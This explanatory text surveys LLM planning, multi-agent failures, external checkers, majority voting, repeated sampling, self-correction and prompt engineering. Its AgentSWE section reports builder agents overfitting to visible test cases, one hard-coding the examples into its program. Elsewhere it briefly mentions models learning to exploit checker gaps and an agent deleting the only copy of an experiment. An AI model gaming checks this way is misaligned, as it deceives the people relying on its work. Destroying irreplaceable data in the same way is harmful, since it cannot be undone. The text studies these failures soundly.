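Stechly and colleagues conclude that chain of thought helps only when the examples closely match the new problem, but their own figures are less clear-cut. The method for all Blocksworld puzzles did nearly as well as the narrow one with GPT-4 and better with Claude 3 Opus. The drop in accuracy on taller stacks is stronger evidence for their conclusion. It was sharp with every prompt, even though a taller stack only requires repeating the same step more times.

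They also repeated the test of joining the last letters of words, this time with GPT-4 Turbo. Accuracy was 10% without any working, 51% with correct worked examples and 48% with examples whose reasoning was wrong. Adding "let's think step by step" without any examples did just as well. The model evidently benefited from writing out its steps but did not learn the method from the examples.

In a third test, GPT-4 Turbo had to simplify long expressions with one-digit numbers. It got every operation right in isolation, but its accuracy still fell as the expressions grew. Stechly and colleagues infer that errors in single steps can't be the cause, and that the model failed to learn the procedure. The experiment with running totals, where models had trouble combining skills they had mastered separately, suggests another explanation: the model may make mistakes in the middle of a long text on operations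 it gets right in isolation.

Verma and colleagues applied similar tests to ReAct. The standard ALFWorld prompt contains two examples of the same type of chore as the new one. The researchers changed only these examples.

| Change to the examples | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the beginning | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced with irrelevant text | 36.6% | 30.0% |
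| Objects and places renamed with synonyms | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| One example from another type of chore | 16.6% | 60.0% |
| Both examples from another type of chore | 0% | 6.6% |

The last row is the most important because the agents almost always failed without an example of the right type, even though most actions are the same in all the chores. The success rates of two GPT-3.5 models also fell sharply. One of them completed 52% of the chores that involved putting two objects somewhere when given examples of that type, but only 9% when the examples involved one object. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were largely copying a very similar example. If so, the person writing the prompt needs a suitable example for every type of task, which is impractical when the task is unfamiliar.

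They also argue that the content of the thoughts hardly matters, but their evidence for this is weaker. When irrelevant text replaced the useful thoughts, GPT-4 did better, but Claude 3 Opus fell from 34 successes in 60 chores to 18. With only 60 chores per model, differences of a few points mean little.

Neither critique tested a reasoning model. Such models write out their working without needing examples, and o1-preview's success on ordinary Blocksworld puzzles shows how much difference this can make. In ALFWorld, a model trained by reinforcement learning also did much better than a ReAct agent. Some of the search now also happens within the model's own working. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) gives models standing instructions to list candidates, check them and stop once they have the answer, all within one reply.

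Models therefore probably need nearly identical examples much less than they did in 2024. But current models may still apply a new procedure less reliably than a familiar one. The drop in o1-preview's score on disguised puzzles suggests that early reasoning models did. Present-day agents still use the loop of actions and observations, which has lasted better than the ReAct prompt.

### An orchestrator and its workers

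An orchestrating model can write the steps itself after reading the task. Suppose a company wants to compare the parental leave policies of twelve competitors. The orchestrator writes twelve assignments, and the harness sends each to a separate worker, which can be another run of the same model or a run of a different model. Every worker starts with an empty context, reads one company's documents and returns half a page. The orchestrator then combines the answers.

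Nobody had to set the number of assignments in advance, and the workers can run at the same time without filling one another's contexts. But each worker has only the information in its assignment. If the orchestrator doesn't specify a unit, one worker may count working days and another calendar days, and the final table will mix the two. A single agent reading all the documents would have a better chance of noticing the mismatch.

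In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the best-known study of how such systems fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), their collection grew to more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, which they used to define 14 types of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from an analysis of over 200 runs:

- Problems of specification and design made up 41.8% of failures. For example, an agent ignores its instructions or repeats a finished step.
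- Misalignment between agents made up 36.9%. An agent may drift away from its assignment, or guess when it should ask for clarification.
- Poor checking made up 21.3%, such as when a system stops too early or approves a wrong result.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all of these failures, because even capable people do badly in a badly designed organisation. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, with 150 tasks and five frameworks. In that version, defining the agents' roles more clearly and changing how they worked together did not solve the problem either.

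Many failures in this classification can occur with a single agent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the classification to runs of its own agents and reports 15.7% for repeated steps and 13.2% for actions that contradict the agent's stated reasoning. Ignoring another agent's input accounts for 1.9%, and withholding information for 0.8%. A better model could well reduce the repeated steps and the contradictions.

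Better models should also reduce formatting errors. *MASLab* (2025) examined the AgentVerse framework, in which one model must list the agents to recruit in a set format. With a fairly small Qwen model, formatting errors caused more than half of the failures on two of three test sets. These errors reflect the limits of small 2024-era models more than a problem with teamwork between agents.

Other failures come from the way a system combines its agents' work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases from a forecasting experiment. In one, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, agents criticised one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. More capable agents might still defer to a mistaken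 majority, and adding more agents would not help.

It is still hard to say how common such exchanges are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer classification, covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. Some of the same exchanges may occur in successful runs, where they do no harm. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues report that the harness often limits an agent more than its model does, but they list the exact split between the two as an open problem.

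### Letting other software decide

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and co-author of both critiques, also proposed an alternative. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a design in which the model proposes a plan and external software checks whether it is valid.

For a Blocksworld puzzle, the checker goes through the proposed moves in order. If a move would lift a block with another on top, the checker rejects the plan, and the harness can return the error to the model for another attempt. The checker accepts a plan only if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal. It ignores the model's confidence, whereas in the Game of 24 the model rated its own partial solutions. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) combines these approaches. Its Blocksworld example uses a model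 to propose moves, scores to choose which partial plan to extend, and a simulator to decide when the goal has been reached.

A sound checker guarantees that any plan it accepts follows its rules, but the model may never produce such a plan, and the rules may not describe the real situation. Suppose a traveller wants a three-day trip to Rome for under €600. Software can add up the prices and reject a four-minute rail connection. But if nobody has entered a museum's Monday closure, it will approve a Monday visit.

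A conventional planner can also work out the sequence of actions, after the model has turned the traveller's request into a formal list of possible actions, conditions and goals. This uses the model's broad knowledge, such as how long people usually spend in a museum, without relying on it to keep track of every condition. The main risk is then a mistake in the translation. If the model leaves out the fact that the traveller uses a wheelchair, the planner may choose a route with stairs because it meets every listed condition.

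Kambhampati's group also offers an explanation for earlier reports that language models could plan. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) summarises it as follows: either the parts of those tasks didn't affect one another much, or a person kept prompting until the plan looked right. This fits the results for chains fairly well. Twelve leave policies can go to twelve workers because one company's policy doesn't affect another's. In a house renovation, however, the electrician has to finish before the plasterer closes the wall.

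The paper's claim that language models can't plan by themselves now looks too strong, at least for puzzles of the size that o1-preview solved. But the case for an external checker still holds, because a model that solves 97.8% of the puzzles gives a wrong plan for about one in 45, and without a checker the user can't tell which one.

### A million moves without a mistake

Several answers from the same model can sometimes substitute for a checker when none is available. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Their system, MAKER, correctly made all 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves of the shortest solution.

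Each move had its own prompt, which contained the rules, a method for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to give the next move and the resulting position, which then went into the prompt for the following move. No prompt included the full list of earlier moves, so the context stayed short and contained no old mistakes.

Even with short prompts, a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would make about 10,500 mistakes over the whole puzzle. MAKER therefore queried the model several times for each move and accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other.

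The effect is easy to calculate if there is only one possible wrong answer and the votes are independent. Suppose the right answer wins by a + k votes to a. The probability of that particular sequence of votes is p^(a+k) × (1 − p)^a. If every vote in it were reversed, the wrong answer would win by the same margin, and the probability would be p^a × (1 − p)^(a+k). The winning sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever the value of a. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, and the chance of accepting the wrong one is

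1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

For p = 0.99, the odds are 99^k to 1:

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong move | Expected mistakes in the whole puzzle | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes mistakes about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times longer at the same risk. The number of votes per move therefore grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

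Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning. When its answers were short, its error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. At exactly that rate, requiring a lead of two votes would give a perfect run 35% of the time, and a lead of three would give one 99.9% of the time. They chose three, which required more than 3.1 million calls.

Real votes aren't fully independent, because some positions may be hard for the model every time. If it gets a particular move right only 40% of the time, voting with a required lead of three will pick the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead will lower that further. One such move in a million is enough to spoil the run. MAKER discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This had little effect on the average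 error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

The result puts Apple's experiment in a new light, since the models there hardly benefited from being given the method. MAKER's model could follow a method almost perfectly when it had to make only one move at a time. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from carrying out a long procedure in one text, and splitting up the work can largely remove that problem. (Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could do the job, but they wanted to find out how reliable model calls could become.)

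But MAKER did not have to find a plan, because the researchers supplied the method and made each step a single move. They distinguished "insight", coming up with a strategy, from "execution", and tested only execution. As a result, every prompt had exactly one right answer and contained everything needed to find it.

Few tasks come in this form. If a website has to move to a new server and none of a hundred voters knows how much disk space is free, they may well agree on the same wrong assumption. Voting also requires answers that match. Two correct emails to a customer will rarely be identical, although another model could judge whether they mean the same thing.

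Larger steps don't avoid the difficulty. If each call had to produce 500 moves and the model got 99% of single moves right, a whole block would be correct less than 1% of the time. The system would have to generate a huge number of answers before enough of them agreed, and by Meyerson and colleagues' formula the cost would be more than 100 times as high. Someone therefore has to do most of the planning by finding small steps that the model usually gets right and that lead to the goal in the chosen order.

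Meyerson and colleagues have begun to use models to break problems down as well. In a preliminary version of the system, some agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others vote on the proposals. The system repeats this until the pieces are small enough to solve, then combines the answers. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, though schools already teach a way to split that problem.

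## When can trial and error replace planning?

Someone who has forgotten the code of a three-digit bicycle lock can find it by trying all 1,000 combinations. Each attempt takes a second or two, and the lock opens only for the right one. The same approach fails at a cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs. MAKER solved its puzzle because people already knew the method and could cut it into small steps. When nobody knows the method, an agent may still succeed by attempting the task, checking the result and trying again, as long as it can try enough options in the time available, the check is reliable and failed attempts do no serious harm.

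### Many attempts at one task

Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a 20% chance per attempt, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so pass@10 is 89%.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers make n attempts, count the c successes and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success:

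pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of five attempts succeeded, four of the ten possible pairs include it, and pass@2 is 40%. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts alone could improve a model's results. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one worked for 56% of the problems. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt.

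Repeated attempts solve fewer problems than the average success rate suggests, because problems differ in difficulty and some remain unsolved on every attempt. If every problem had offered a 15.9% chance, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an example from mathematics, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them, but the measured success rates for each problem imply only 61%.

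### Why the checker matters so much

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. A user needs one answer, so a checker has to pick it out. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts with a 20% success rate, it accepts the 20 right answers and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 71% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts can't raise that share, because they all go through the same checker.

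Iyengar's formula gives the chance of ending up with a right answer when an agent may make up to N attempts and submits the first one accepted:

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted (20% in the example), and s is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, whether right or wrong (28%). As N grows, S approaches a/s, the same 71%.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer, perfect checker | Right answer, imperfect checker | Wrong answer, imperfect checker | No answer, imperfect checker |
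|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 44.8% | 17.9% | 37.3% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 68.8% | 27.5% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 71.4% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

With few attempts, the imperfect checker does nearly as well as the perfect one. As attempts increase, the extra ones mostly turn "no answer" into a mix of right and wrong answers.

Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. A checker that rejects half of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one just doubles the average number of attempts. But the agent must be able to try again. Iyengar reports that when a coding agent had only one attempt at each problem, using a model to judge and filter its repairs lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

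Hard tasks require a much better checker. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, the checker from the example accepts 2 right answers and almost 10 wrong ones out of 100, so only 17% of accepted answers are right. To get back to 71%, the checker would have to accept fewer than 1% of wrong answers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that trial and error on coding tasks is limited by checkers that accept wrong programs. They used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the checker, and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Many of the weaker models therefore could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

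They also penalized wrong programs, and the best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if computation was free. The example above shows why. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one loses c, an accepted answer is worth 0.71 − 0.29c on average at a 20% success rate, which is positive as long as c is below 2.5. At a 2% success rate, the average becomes negative once c exceeds about 0.2. The agent can't tell in advance how hard a task is, but one still unsolved after several attempts is probably hard, so the next accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

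The 56% on SWE-bench Lite also relied on tests to identify the successful attempts. Those tests came from the real repairs, and a developer with a new bug doesn't have such tests yet. For mathematics problems without an automatic checker, Brown and colleagues tried majority votes and reward models, which are models trained to score answers. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which the best method chose a right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

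Asking several judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Using nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference on that set. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the extra judgements improved results by up to 4.8 percentage points.

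Iyengar also found that wrong programs from stronger models pass HumanEval's original tests more often, from 1.5% for the small Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, who measured how many accepted programs were wrong, because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 97% of its accepted programs are right, compared with 88% for a model that is right 10% of the time and has 1.5% of its wrong programs pass.

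### Reflexion and Self-Refine

Repeated sampling discards whatever a failed attempt revealed. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method of the same name that keeps some of it without changing the model. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the harness adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt.

In one example from ALFWorld, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It takes a mug from desk 1, which also has a lamp, then walks to desk 2 and tries twice to switch on a lamp that isn't there. In its note afterwards, the agent blames the order of its search, which wasn't really the problem, but it also records that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug and turns on the lamp.

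Over 12 trials, Reflexion completed 130 of 134 such chores. Even a crude signal of failure was useful. The harness ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions.

For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests. GPT-4 with Reflexion solved 91% of HumanEval, compared with 80% without it, but on MBPP, a similar set of tasks, the score fell from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests. Programs that passed all the model's tests were wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP.

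"Reflexion: Language Agents with Verbal Reinforcement Learning" also tests the parts of its method separately, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% without Reflexion and 68% with it. It still solved 60% when it had tests but no written notes. With notes but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it kept changing programs that already worked.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) removed the outside signal altogether. The same model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, for up to four rounds. Results improved by about 20 percentage points on average over seven kinds of task. GPT-4 improved from 15% to 45% at writing a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, a task in which a missing word is easy to spot on rereading.

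Mathematics was the exception, with gains of at most 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

### Correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that models could become less accurate when they reviewed their own answers. They asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer and then answer again. On the GSM8K word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense.

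Earlier studies had reported improvements from review because their software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, so the review could not spoil a correct answer. Huang and colleagues reproduced those gains, but they disappeared when the model had to decide for itself whether to stop. They also questioned the reported result on a task that involved writing sentences with required words. A clearer first prompt scored 81.8% without any review, and adding the review reduced this to 75.1%.

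Reviewing an accurate model's answers is risky because many right answers could be spoiled and few wrong ones need fixing. At 90% accuracy, there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so a review raises accuracy only if it fixes wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At GPT-4's 95.5% accuracy, it must fix them at more than about 21 times that rate.

A better model's mistakes may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. It suggests that strong models make fewer careless slips, so most of their remaining errors come from a deeper misunderstanding. Rechecking the work won't help much if the model still has the same misunderstanding.

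None of this applies to an agent that gets an error message or a failed test, because it then has new information.

### Training models to correct themselves

Huang and colleagues tested models that had no special training in self-correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers. Before this training, the model solved 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems on the first attempt and 41.4% after a request to correct any errors. On the second attempt, it corrected wrong answers to 4.6% of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

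Showing the model examples of successful corrections taught it mainly to leave its answers alone. The researchers therefore let it practise on its own first attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. Its second attempts had been 11.2 points worse than its first, and after this training they were 4.4 points better. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 1.4% of problems instead of 15.8%. The share of problems where the model corrected a wrong answer rose by only about one point.

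Reasoning models do much of their checking before they give an answer. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1 learned to recheck and backtrack from rewards for its results alone, though models without such training already did some of this. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that ordinary open models often corrected errors the researchers had planted in their reasoning.

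In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected planted errors in 42.7% of cases on one set of problems and 81.9% on another. So the absolute "cannot" in Huang and colleagues' title no longer holds for mathematics. But a planted error may be easier to notice than one that comes from the model's own misunderstanding.

Agents do not yet correct their own errors reliably. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) examined how Qwen3-8B handled long tasks with tools. The model made at least one error in 84% of its runs, corrected 19% of its wrong steps, and fixed every error in only 14% of the runs that contained errors.

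The training method ReflectPO has an agent attempt the same task several times. Software then looks for points where attempts with the same beginning led to different results, and for loops in which the agent repeated itself. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider. The software restores a saved copy of the environment, and the agent continues from there with the hint. If the new result is better, training makes the actions that led to it more likely. The text used for this update omits the hint, so the agent learns to act that way without it.

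ReflectPO raised Qwen3-8B's overall score on two benchmarks from 39.6 to 45.4, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 41.3. About half of ReflectPO's advantage came from a better way of crediting individual actions, without any practice in recovering from mistakes. Ordinary training hardly changed the recovery rates, and ReflectPO's were only 2.5 to 2.7 points higher. The agent became better at its tasks but still left roughly four out of five wrong steps uncorrected.

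### Proofs, ports and agents made to order

Formal mathematics has the strongest checkers. Lean, a programming language for proofs, checks that every step follows from the ones before. A model can try thousands of proofs of a small result, and Lean will reject every invalid one.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), from the newsletter Understanding AI, reports a much larger case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), from the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and these communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several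 independent checks. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a different statement, but for this they only have to read the statement and its definitions, not the whole proof.

Software rarely has a checker this strong, but a port comes fairly close. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the language Zig to Rust. The old version had about 535,000 lines, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. The existing program defined the right behaviour, so anyone could run both versions on the same input and compare the results. Rust's compiler also rejects many kinds of memory error before the program runs. A new program has no earlier version to compare with, and its users may not agree on what it should do.

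Proofs and ports also allow checks along the way, which can save a lot of work. Suppose a task has ten stages and the agent gets each one right half the time. If it can check only the final result, it needs 1,024 complete attempts on average, or more than 10,000 stages of work. If it can check each stage and repeat only that one, it needs about 20 stages of work. Without these checks, someone has to plan well enough to make success on the whole task reasonably likely.

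*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite situation, in which the checker covers little of the task. Coding agents had to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Each coding agent received a written description of what the customer wanted and two example cases. It could submit a version, get a score on the examples and revise its work. Six hidden cases then tested the finished product.

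In 11 of the 50 runs that started from nothing, the builder's final score on the examples was at least 90 out of 100. The agents from those 11 runs averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One builder had written the two examples into its program.

Some drop was inevitable because the hidden cases deliberately covered requirements that the examples left out. But the written description included those requirements, so a builder could have designed its own tests for them. Another part of the study gives cleaner evidence of fitting to the examples, because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The builders had to improve existing agents, and they gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 59.4 points on the visible cases by matching keywords to ready-made instructions, but lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

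On two tasks, going from no examples to two raised the hidden score by about 30 points, but four examples did no better than two. Telling builders to write more cases and test their agents from start to finish raised one score from 39.2 to 48.9 and hardly changed the other. That increase was within the normal variation between runs. The builders included GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better.

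Ordinary repairs have a milder form of this problem. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), four models produced 644 repairs that passed the usual tests of whether a program works. A second set of tests checked further constraints on the repairs, and 34.3% failed.

A weak checker can still help an agent choose between versions of its work. *OWE-Bench* (2026) distinguishes judging which version is better from judging whether any version will work reliably in use, and predicts that the first will be easier. For example, two examples may be enough to show that one PDF translator is better than another, even if neither is good enough for the customer.

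### Cheap, reversible and varied attempts

Trial and error needs cheap attempts as well as a good checker. At a 20% success rate, an agent needs an average of five attempts to succeed, and at 2% it needs fifty. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But if a person needs ten minutes to review each attempt, reviewing 250 attempts takes more than 40 hours.

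Attempts also have to be reversible. Reflexion reset the simulated household after every failure, and ReflectPO restored saved copies of its environment. The agent that deleted the only copy of a long experiment could not undo its mistake. If each attempt has a 1% chance of doing permanent damage, ten attempts together have an almost 10% chance, even if one of them solves the task.

Often an agent can practise on something that is safe to break. When it moves a website to a new server, it can set up that server with a copy of the data while the old one keeps running. If the attempt fails, the agent can erase the new server and start again, and visitors aren't affected until the final switch. But a rehearsal tests only what the copy contains, so an agent that writes ten drafts of an email still has to predict how the customer will react.

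Finally, trial and error works only if the attempts differ. Reflexion didn't improve the agent's results in WebShop, the simulated online shop, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials. After a failed search, the agent needed a quite different query, but its notes didn't lead to one. Choosing tokens at random adds some variety, though often only in the wording. Using a second model helps less than it should, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar calculated that mixing one pair of models would add 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

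### Moving the attempts into training

In reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, the trial and error happens before anyone uses the model. *ReGRPO* (2026) uses a common version of it, which scores a group of attempts at the same task and compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and each success earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempts get an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison, so it must be able to solve the tasks at least occasionally.

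The failed attempts happen during training, at the developer's expense, and users get a model that more often succeeds on the first try. A finished model's apparent planning may partly result from many such attempts at similar tasks. Trial and error can therefore be useful even for actions that can't be undone, if the model has practised them in a realistic simulation.

Long tasks make this kind of learning slow. *SRPO* (2026) points out that a final pass or fail carries about the same small amount of information whether the attempt took five steps or five hundred. It also doesn't show which step was wrong, so SRPO and ReflectPO both use written reflections to turn one result into more specific guidance.

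A weak checker does more lasting damage in training than in use. A wrong answer that passes the tests in use harms only that task, but rewarding such answers in training makes the model more likely to produce them again. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained this way may learn to exploit gaps in the checker instead of solving the task.

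## What does prompt engineering cost, and what does it gain?

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change its prompt. Prompt engineering means writing a prompt, testing it and revising it until the model does the task well. Finding a good prompt takes time at the start. After that, every run costs money, because providers charge by the token. A new version of the model may also respond differently to a prompt that used to work, so someone has to keep testing the prompt.

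### Finding a prompt that works

In 2023, even prompt changes that didn't affect meaning could matter a great deal. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the instructions, examples and questions the same and varied only the layout. For instance, one version might have its labels in capitals, while another might have a different punctuation mark after "Passage" or Roman numerals for the answer options.

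Researchers tried ten random prompt layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using open models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. The typical performance gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Bigger models, more examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions did not eliminate these gaps. With GPT-3.5 and 320 layouts, the median gap was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

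The 76-point gap is the worst case, and the gap between the best and worst layouts tends to grow as researchers try more of them. A developer who picks one layout will usually get a score somewhere between the two. But a difference of a few points is enough to mislead someone choosing between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points, there was a 14% chance that a different layout would put the other model ahead by at least 2 points.

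Sclar and colleagues could search hundreds of layouts for GPT-3.5 at an average cost of less than $10 per task. But they already had questions with known answers, so software could score each layout. Someone writing a prompt for a new purpose usually has to collect such questions first.

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, observed how people without AI expertise write prompts. They gave ten participants a chatbot design tool and asked them to improve a bot that guides a cook through a recipe. The tool supported systematic prompt testing, but nobody used that feature, according to a summary by the blog Chuniversiteit. Participants changed something, chatted with the bot for a while and drew broad conclusions from one success or failure. They also tended to write instructions as they would for a person.

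A single test of a prompt is unreliable when its results vary. Suppose the old prompt works 60% of the time and the new one 80%. If the designer tries each once, the new prompt will look better in 32% of cases and worse in 12%. In the other 56%, both will work or both will fail. The designer would need dozens of trials of each to be fairly sure which prompt is better, which is tedious by hand.

### Polite requests, expert roles and step-by-step instructions

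Tips that work for every question would save people this effort, and many guides offer them. The Wharton School's Prompting Science Reports tested several. In the first report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer each of the hard science questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times with every version of the prompt.

With GPT-4o, starting a question with "Please" rather than "I order you to" changed the share of right answers to individual questions by up to 60 percentage points. Chance alone can't explain a gap that large. With 100 answers for each wording, random variation in the difference has a standard deviation of at most about 7 points, so the largest of the test's 198 differences would typically be around 20 points. But politeness helped with some questions and hurt with others, so the effects evened out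 over the whole set. Users can't exploit this, because they would have to know in advance which questions politeness helps with.

Telling the model how to format its answer was more useful, and scores fell when the researchers removed that instruction. Assigning a role, such as "tax expert", helped less. The fourth study in the series, covered in Penn Today, contradicts advice from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to give models such roles. Meincke says this is because personas matter less now than when language models first came out.

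Asking a model to think step by step has also become less useful, although it began with much better evidence. In the original experiments, Wei and colleagues found that the method still improved arithmetic when they changed the examples or the person who wrote them. The size of the gain varied widely, and it did not carry over fully from one model to another. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) points out that Google itself reported that step-by-step prompts hurt its PaLM 2 model's performance on certain datasets.

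*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024) then retested the method on several models and benchmarks. With the models combined, the largest gain was 2.78%, on the arithmetic problems in NumGLUE, and it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Asking for an explanation can add little when models already give one, but accuracy did not improve significantly even where the models wrote at length only because of the prompt.

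Step-by-step working is still just as important, but reasoning models write it without being asked, so users no longer gain much by asking for it.

### Instructions that arrive piecemeal

People rarely state everything they want in their first message. A user might ask for a program that sorts invoices, then mention that unpaid ones go on top, and only later that some invoices have no date. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models perform when instructions arrive gradually. They cut 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving word problems.

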